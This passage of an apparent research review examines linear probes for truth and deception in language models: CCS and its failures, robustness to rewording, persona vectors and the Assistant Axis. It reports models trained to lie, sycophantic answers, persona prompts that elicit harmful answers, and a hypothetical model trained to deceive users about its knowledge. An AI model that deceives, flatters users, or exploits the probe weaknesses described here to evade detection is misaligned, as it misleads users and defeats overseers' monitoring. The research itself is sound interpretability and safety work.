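The balance between g and p changes as the model processes a statement. In Marks and Tegmark's 13B model, the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. The formula predicts this sequence if p starts longer than g and ends shorter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe fitted to plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, g and p each accounted for about a third of the truth-related variance. In the middle layers, where g dominates, the plain-city probe generalized well to negations. The two-dimensional picture thus seems to describe one stage of the computation, after which the general direction remains.

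Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures with negation come from weak models more than from weak probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. But beating chance is a weak test, and they probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where g and p are about equally strong, so the failures on two topics may be due more to the layer than to the model.

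Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. On statements about animals, the probes had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 with a copy that had random weights.

### From statements to answers

If a probe tracks truth, it should also work on answers to questions. Bao and colleagues took probes fitted to simple statements and applied them to multiple-choice exam questions, trivia, questions about a supplied passage, and summaries of news articles. The probes performed above chance on all four, and on the exam questions they did better than probes trained on exam questions. They also performed almost equally well whether all five worked examples in the prompt were correct or three were wrong. If the probes measured agreement with the pattern of the earlier answers, they should have performed worse when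 some of those answers were wrong.

In their practical test, the probe was far from a dependable fact-checker. Llama-3.1-8B answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was informative, but also that the probe accepted about 65% of the wrong answers. The model may have had no means of recognising some of these errors, in which case a probe of its activations could not have caught them.

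### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more widely, on Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. One true fictional statement is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on any one kind generalized well to the others, and a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Since the shared direction also separates true from false statements about fiction, it cannot represent only truth about the real world.

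Two further datasets did not fit the pattern, with AUROCs of around 0.55. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a supposed expert favouring one answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the expert's answer with cases where the expert had favoured the model's original answer. They call the switches sycophantic lies, but a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in the subject may have revised its assessment. A probe that tracks the model's current assessment should then be near chance. However, a probe trained on these cases separated them almost perfectly, so the activations do differ between them. The difference could be one of honesty, or it could just reflect whether the expert's answer matches the one the model would otherwise have given.

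For the second dataset, they prompted the model with "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They counted false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should therefore have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for compliance with the request should have one near 1, so a result near 0.55 fits neither.

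Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training sets fail to reveal it, but a joint probe can succeed even when the domains share no truth direction. Suppose that one domain has its true statements at (1, 0) and its false ones at (−1, 0), while another has them at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the first has the direction (1, 0) and is at chance on the second, while a probe trained on both has the direction (1, 1) and is perfect on both. The joint probe must also rate false statements as honest when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so it does not detect literal truth. The evidence of a shared direction is much better for the five basic kinds of statement, because there the probes transferred to kinds they were not trained on.

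There is also good evidence of narrow directions. Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a direction to all domains and removed it from the activations, then removed directions that only some domains shared. They still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the rest. This is the basis for their hypothesis that truth directions form a spectrum.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes how these directions relate to each other. Probes trained on four of the basic kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophancy cases in the base versions of both Llama-8B and Llama-70B. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. The same shift appeared in two Qwen models, but only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. So a truth probe validated on a base model may work less well on the assistant built from it.

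Ying and colleagues also show why two truth directions can look unrelated and still work on each other's data. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions was often near zero even when transfer was excellent, and it explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that weights each direction in activation space by how much the test data vary along it explained 98%. For directions u and v and the test data's covariance matrix Σ, it is

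uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is not very surprising that it predicts transfer. The result still weakens the argument that truth must be several unrelated things because its directions are nearly perpendicular.

Steering Llama-8B gave a weaker result than Marks and Tegmark's interventions. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the model's activations while it assessed correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The two studies used different models and methods, so the results aren't directly comparable. They would be consistent if models use a truth direction when asked to judge a statement but rely on it much less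 when recalling an answer.

### Instructions and harder statements

Most of this evidence comes from simple statements that require the model to recall one or two facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examines harder tasks, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

Probes for plain city statements transferred well to negations and to pairs joined with "and", but poorly to counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on such lists but had an AUROC of about 0.6 on lists of five. Training directly on lists of five raised this only to about 0.75, and the drop began at three cities. Performance also dropped in arithmetic, where a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on sums with three.

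These failures are weaker evidence against the view that the probes track truth than they seem. A model of this size may be unable to count the cities by the end of the sentence, and the experimenters did not compare the probes with the model's own accuracy. If the model has not worked out the answer, its activations contain no judgment for a probe to detect. The results do show that a probe can at best track the model's judgment of a statement, and only if the model has made one by the token being probed.

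Truth directions also depend on the prompt. Asking "Is the following correct?" before each statement produced truth directions with low cosine similarity to those for bare statements. Directions from differently worded questions about correctness were similar to one another. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts with the question but not without it. A prefix of random words of the same length left the pattern across layers almost unchanged, and the instruction "Read the following sentence" changed it but did not produce the same transfer. In Llama models at least, a request to judge correctness seems to make the model represent different kinds of truth along a common direction. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting.

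### Larger models and trained liars

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This extends the trend that Marks and Tegmark saw across three sizes of Llama 2.

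Cooney also trained 13 models to lie and used their written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. Both probes were much less accurate on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

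## Does the truth score survive changes of wording, added opinions and fictional content?

Most truth probes learn from labels, so they depend on people knowing which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and was meant to work even where people are mistaken or cannot check. CCS searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, on the theory that few features other than truth behave this way.

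### Searching for truth without labels

CCS answers each yes-or-no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activation at the end of each text. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

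[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, since it is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
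| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and kept the more accurate one.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, and logistic regression trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result was encouraging for efforts to detect what a model represents as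 true separately from what it outputs, but it comes from a single model.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe could compute h from the activations, or that training would produce such a probe.

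An irrelevant word in the prompt can change what a CCS probe detects. In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a sentence calling the review positive or negative. CCS classified the reviews well. When the researchers added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

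Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic prompt, which described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did no better than chance on the review itself. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

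A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion on the test item. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the worked examples showed Alice always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics.

This looks like evidence that CCS can find a character's beliefs instead of the model's, although Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may only have been detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

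### How an irrelevant word can satisfy the loss

The word "Banana" or "Shed" is the same in both texts of a pair, so it is puzzling that a probe can satisfy the consistency term by detecting it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model also represents combinations of features. Let s be +1 if the text calls the review positive and −1 if it calls it negative, and let a be +1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative. The text is true when s and a match, so its truth is s × a. Let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Like truth, s × w changes sign between the two texts of every pair, so a probe could satisfy the consistency term by reading s × w if the activations contain it.

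Subtracting averages doesn't remove s × w, because half of the texts that say "positive" end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the product averages zero among them. Truth survives the subtraction for the same reason. When Alice's opinion replaces w, the product records whether the label in the text matches her opinion, which is the simpler explanation that Farquhar and colleagues had offered.

The direction CCS picks then depends largely on which feature varies most. Let X and Y be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction, each averaging zero after the subtraction. The variance of their difference is

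Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the variance when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A low CCS loss therefore goes with a large difference within pairs, whatever causes the difference. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS mostly agreed with a simpler method that ignores consistency and uses the direction along which the pair differences vary most.

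### What later variants achieved

Laurito and colleagues propose grouping the pairs before subtracting averages. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels anything that changes sign between them, including truth. Clustering these averages can then separate "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts without using the truth signal. Inside the "Banana" cluster, s × w is +1 for every text that says "positive", so subtracting the cluster's average removes it, while truth remains because it still varies within the cluster.

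In Mistral-7B, this recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| Addition to the prompt | Method | Ordinary averages | Averages within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random word | Direction of greatest variation | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | Direction of greatest variation | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion, so the truth was easy to decode in both cases. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion interfered with the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They tested three models and could not reproduce the result involving her dislike of capitalism in any of them. These findings do not affect the theorem, but how often CCS fails in practice evidently depends on the model.

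Clustering doesn't stop the accuracy of CCS from depending on the prompt's instructions. Farquhar and colleagues had found that CCS became more accurate on common misconceptions when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. In Laurito and colleagues' version, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.76 with the professor and to 0.73 with similar instructions but no professor, so most of the gain came from the instructions rather than the character. Clustering changed these figures by at most 0.01. Logistic regression, which is trained on labels, scored 0.81 with all three prompts. The instructions therefore seem to have made truth more prominent in the activations without making it easier to decode with labels.

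Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter logical requirements would fix the method, because predicting internet text probably requires representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Any coherent set of these beliefs would satisfy the laws of logic, even if the beliefs were false. This objection seems to me more serious than the problem of random words, which are easy to notice and remove.

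The same problem limits *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026), which uses CCS to check whether models represent harmful and safe claims as opposites. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the paper's two consistency measures by 0.27 and 0.32 on average in the larger models. The measures differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 between two differently constructed datasets with real negations. They therefore respond to the meaning of "not", but a direction for social acceptability could produce the same pattern, since it too would put "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields" at opposite ends.

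### Rewording the statements

Labels largely solve the banana problem, because a word that is equally common in true and false examples doesn't help a probe separate them. But a probe trained with labels may still fail to decode truth when the wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* on ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used simple true and false statements from True-False, as well as questions from MMLU (exams), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), each joined to a correct or incorrect answer.

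They then altered the texts in five ways:

- between one and five typing errors;
- stray punctuation marks, at intervals from every 25 characters down to every 5;
- an unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have";
- machine translation into French and Spanish;
- negation, with the labels reversed to match.

Haller and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, to measure how unlike the training text each version was. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In OLMo, whose training data are public, texts with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in those data (the correlation between perplexity and phrase frequency was −0.69).

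On the unaltered True-False statements, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC declined as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues summarised the decline as the slope of a fitted line. The slopes for linear probes on four of the models were:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
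| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These numbers are slopes, not drops in AUROC, which could not be as large as 3.35. A slope can be steep because the AUROC fell a lot or because the model's perplexity rose only a little, so the numbers do not establish that the 70B model is the most fragile. The zeros for Gemma do not show that it is robust either, because a probe that starts near chance has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama, with a starting AUROC of 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason.

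Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so a decline in performance means that true and false statements became harder to separate along any direction at that layer. This is a more serious problem than one direction failing to transfer. A deployed probe keeps its original direction, so it would probably do even worse.

However, the retrained probes separated true from false statements as well when the statements were negated as they did with the originals, as Bürger and colleagues' account predicts. The failures that Levinstein and Herrmann reported therefore probably came from the direction their probes learned, not from information missing from the activations.

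For the other changes, Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form that depends on familiar wording. Another possibility is that a model processes a sentence poorly when it has a stray mark every five characters. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether the True-False statements were correct, its own answers deteriorated with a slope of −0.64, steeper than the probe's. A probe that tracks the model's judgement should get worse when that judgement does. The decline was also at least as steep for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge does not explain it.

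Translating the claims barely raised their perplexity, but it lowered the AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B's probes more than did other changes that raised perplexity by a similar amount. Translation errors may account for part of the drop. If they don't account for most of it, the probes' performance depends on the language of a claim as well as its content.

### Places that do not exist

Some statements are neither true nor false, but a two-class probe still gives them a score, because it can compute a weighted sum for any activation. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad test 16 models on statements about invented cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They generated the names from letter sequences in real ones, so that spelling alone would not reveal which were invented.

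The two-class probes could also label a statement "neither". Held-out examples showed which scores were typical of true and of false statements, and a statement counted as "neither" if its score fit both groups or neither group. This did not work well, because many invented statements got scores typical of true or false ones. An earlier version of the paper describes a difference-of-means probe that gave a high score to "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku".

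Their alternative trains three linear classifiers, for true, false and neither, and combines their outputs into three probabilities. It examines every token instead of only the last one, but training uses the signal only from where the claim becomes complete, such as at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". This probe was much more accurate than the two-class ones and transferred better between claims about cities, medicines and words.

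Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that models have a third kind of signal, distinct from both true and false. The accuracy of the three-class probe is weak evidence for this, because every statement in its third class contains made-up names. A classifier that detected unfamiliar names would do just as well without representing anything about truth. They acknowledge that made-up names are only a stand-in for things a model doesn't know, and suggest testing models on events that happened after their training data ended.

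### Familiarity

Familiarity, meaning how likely it is that a claim or the things it mentions appeared in the model's training data, also confounds ordinary truth probes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) estimated familiarity from the probability that each of 21 models gave to the last part of a statement. On average, true statements ranked as most familiar, followed by false statements, statements from fiction and invented statements. A probe trained on true and false statements could therefore partly be measuring familiarity.

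Negated statements help to separate truth from familiarity, as they do truth from likelihood, because a negated statement with a familiar pairing is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets contain about as many negated statements as affirmative ones, so familiarity is a poor guide to which statements are true. Negation doesn't help with their third class, because the name Staakess is equally unfamiliar with or without "not".

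Fiction is useful here because it offers familiar names without real-world truth. Dies and colleagues use statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and count all of them as not true. Ying and colleagues had counted accurate statements about stories as true, and their probes transferred to them from real facts. The two sets of labels ask for different things, truth in the story and truth in the world, and a probe score has to be read with that choice in mind. (Fiction can also come before the statement instead of inside it, but a science fiction story in the context had only a weak effect on the scores in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.)

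To test stability, Dies and colleagues relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true and retrained a three-class probe of the same design. They then measured the retraction rate, which is the share of real truths accepted by the original probe that the new one rejected. It stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. Relabelling invented statements often caused slightly more retractions than relabelling fictional ones, but not always.

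These low rates show that real truths remain separable from real falsehoods under either labelling. They provide little evidence about whether the original direction works on fiction, because a linear classifier with thousands of weights can often fit a few hundred relabelled examples by changing its direction, while still accepting the same true statements.

The models' answers were far less stable. Dies and colleagues gave the models 100 statements of one kind, then asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of facts that the models had previously called true but no longer did, with one figure for each of the two ways of generating invented names.

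| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.51 and 0.53 | 0.49 and 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Dies and colleagues attribute the larger effect of invented statements to their unfamiliarity. But "neither" counted as a retraction, and after a hundred lines about places like Norminsk, a model might reasonably predict that the next item would be nonsense too. The retracted facts are more informative. They included rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard" in 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio, in 10.

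## Do persona, style and genre have directions of their own?

A truth probe can pick up genre, style or persona only if a simple classifier can decode these properties from the model's activations. Experiments suggest that one can, although the evidence for distinct directions is better for persona than for style.

### Genre

*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi et al., 2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise the genre of a passage from Mistral-7B's activations, averaged over all the passage's tokens. For the first of two datasets, the chat version of Mistral wrote texts in response to 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then cut the texts into chunks and labelled them as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code, and human reviewers removed the mislabelled chunks. The second dataset, CORE, contains web texts in eight categories, such as news reports, opinion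 and personal blogs.

The best classifiers had a macro F1 of 0.98 on the first dataset and 0.71 on CORE. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each genre, so rare genres count as much as common ones. A classifier that labeled every text in CORE a news report would be right 30% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.06. A score of 0.71 is therefore good, especially since some genres, such as news reports and sports reports, are hard to tell apart.

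As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues fitted the same classifiers to a copy of Mistral with random weights, and these did worse. This can't establish their conclusion that the original probes do not rely on spurious correlations, because training improves a network's representation of topic and vocabulary as well as genre. A classifier could still be recognising sports reports by the names of teams. Whether the classifiers detect genre or topic hardly matters for truth probes, since both can be confounders.

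### Style

In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) studied literary style by fine-tuning language models to name either the author or the genre of passages from novels, each only 20 to 50 words long. The two largest models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, chose the right author out of 27 candidates more than half the time and the right genre out of five more than 70% of the time.

Accuracy was lower on novels that were not in the training data. The two models identified the author about 24% of the time, roughly 6.5 times chance, and the genre about 50% of the time, roughly 2.5 times chance. Some of what they had learned was evidently specific to individual novels rather than to their authors.

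Some of Llama-3's success may also come from memory. Before the extra training, it could name the author of 33% of the passages in the authorship dataset, and of 88% of those by Dickens. Flan-T5 XL could name the author of only one passage. It still chose the right genre for 44% of the passages in the genre dataset, compared with 20% expected from guessing, so it probably recognised features of genre without recognising the books.

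Hicke and Mimno altered the passages to find out what the models relied on. Removing capital letters and punctuation slightly reduced accuracy in identifying authors and made little difference for genres. Shuffling the words reduced accuracy far more on both tasks, and Flan-T5 XL then performed worse than a classifier that only counts words. The models therefore used word order as well as the words themselves.

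Hicke and Mimno trained the networks themselves for the task instead of fitting linear probes, so their results don't show that style has a direction. *GEMS* (2026) computes directions for individual styles and for kinds of moral reasoning. The average cosine between pairs of these directions was about 0.80, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean a right angle. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8, because they share a large component, (2, 0, 0), and each has a smaller component of its own. If the *GEMS* directions are like this, the shared component might represent any departure from the model's usual way of writing, and a probe for one style would also respond to others.

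### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method for finding these vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to produce some responses that show the trait and others that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two groups.

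Any two groups of texts would give such a vector, but adding a persona vector to the activations does make the model show the trait. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarizes this work and adds that system prompts, examples in the context and further training can all move a model along the same vectors. It also reports that the "evil" vector breaks down into finer features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theory feature makes truth probes harder to interpret, because it ties a character trait to a kind of false claim.

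### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 275 roles, such as *lawyer* and *leviathan*, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked each model 240 questions under every prompt. They used a judge model to discard responses that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over all tokens of the remaining responses to get the role vector.

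They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component was very similar in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts lay at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. When each component is scaled so that the most extreme roles lie at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the nearest end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine.

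Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a simple difference of means:

axis = μ(default assistant) − μ(roles)

At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in each model.

Steering a model slightly away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt a role completely. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. Steering further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models more resistant to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time.

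A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes only activations that have moved too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation scores 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the score to 5. An activation that scores 6 is unchanged. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

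The axis also detects persona changes that users didn't request. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. In a separate test on Qwen, distance from the assistant end correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the following turn. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. So the axis seems to measure how far the model has moved from its default character, but gives little information about which character it has moved to.

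This direction seems to exist in some form before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and applied it to base models, which have had only pre-training. With the axis applied, the base models' completions of "My job is to" described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often.

### Character or manner of writing?

A bard and an analyst differ in wording as well as character, and the role vectors average over every token of the responses, so the Assistant Axis could partly be a direction for sober, expository prose. Lu and colleagues' results give this some support, because strong steering produced poetic language and the models drifted when users asked for help with a particular authorial voice, such as a "rougher, more ironic" one. A model can fulfil that request while remaining a helpful assistant. But style alone does not easily explain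 why steering changed how the models described themselves and how willing they were to give harmful advice.

Researchers could separate role from style by having a model answer as a pirate in plain prose and as the default assistant in pirate slang. A role direction should group the plain-spoken pirate's answers with those of other pirates, while a style direction should group them with the assistant's usual plain answers. Lu and colleagues did not construct such pairs.

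Whatever mixture they represent, the components of persona space accounted for a large share of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses, between 19.4% and 33.6%. The traits nearest the assistant end of the axis also included "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the other end included "enigmatic" and "subversive". Honest and dishonest characters would therefore probably differ along the axis before either said anything true or false.

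### The Persona Selection Model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah combine results like these into what they call the persona selection model. In this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, during pre-training. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

The model predicts that training a system to write insecure code when nobody has asked for it should make the Assistant more malicious in general, because a person who does this is more likely to be malicious. Experiments have found this effect. It largely disappears when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code, since the same code is then evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues also expect an Assistant that deceives users to produce activations similar to those for deceptive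 people in the pre-training texts. If so, such texts would be useful for fitting deception probes.

They are unsure how complete this explanation is, and give an example of deception without a lying character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics, and Bob would truthfully say he didn't know. Both solutions would mislead users in the same way, but a probe for dishonest characters could detect only the first.

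The forum post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that describing a reasoning model as a persona leaves out much of how it works. To solve a problem, a model may generate an answer, try a different one and compare them. The mechanisms that keep it from repeating the first answer and that compare the two need not belong to any persona, and reinforcement learning strengthens them because they lead to correct answers. The post accepts that a persona can affect which answers the model considers and chooses.

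*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that many of the characters a model can play may not be personas, because they have no stable profile that reappears in other contexts. If so, when a prompt assigns a character in a single line, there may be no definite "persona's view" for a probe to decode.

Both objections are good reasons not to explain what the model does mainly in terms of the persona. They are much weaker reasons to rule it out as a confounder, since a property can affect a probe's score without explaining most of the model's behavior.

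### Deception probes in persona coordinates

If deceptive behaviour comes from deceptive characters, directions computed from characters might generalize better than directions learned from a particular dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2-3B and repeated the experiments on Llama 3-8B. They prompted the model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about situations where someone might leave out damaging information.

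Mahadik and Skapars followed Lu and colleagues' method, averaging the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. The first principal component of these vectors separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the default assistant was near the honest group. They built a second set of directions from sycophantic and critical characters.

They then took ten other datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and reduced each activation to its scores on the first three components. A logistic regression probe fitted to these three scores transferred better between most pairs of datasets than one fitted to the full activation. The gains were largest where the full-activation probe had transferred poorly. Some of the three-score probes did worse than full-activation probes when tested on the dataset they were trained on. Full-activation probes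 transferred well within each of two groups of sycophancy datasets but badly between the groups. Components computed from the deceptive and sycophantic characters together also improved transfer between the two behaviours in many cases.

This pattern is consistent with the idea that persona components leave out details specific to a dataset. But reducing the number of inputs could have a similar effect by itself. The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, and an activation in the smaller model has about 3,000 numbers, so an ordinary probe can easily learn accidental differences. Mahadik and Skapars ran two controls relevant to this, projecting activations onto a random direction and onto the datasets' own principal components, but they based their conclusion on the comparison with full activations.

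It is also unclear whether the components represent deception. The deceptive characters mostly withheld information instead of stating falsehoods, and a spin doctor's answers presumably sound different from an archivist's. One of the test datasets consists of role-playing. A direction for guarded, selective prose or for playing an unscrupulous character might transfer to some of the test datasets. The results are better evidence that character helps predict deceptive behaviour than that the probes detect when the model knows a statement is false.

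### What an angle between two directions shows

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, uses cosines to argue that a persona vector is distinct from both the Assistant Axis and the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. A low cosine shows that two vectors have different directions, but one property may still affect a probe for the other.

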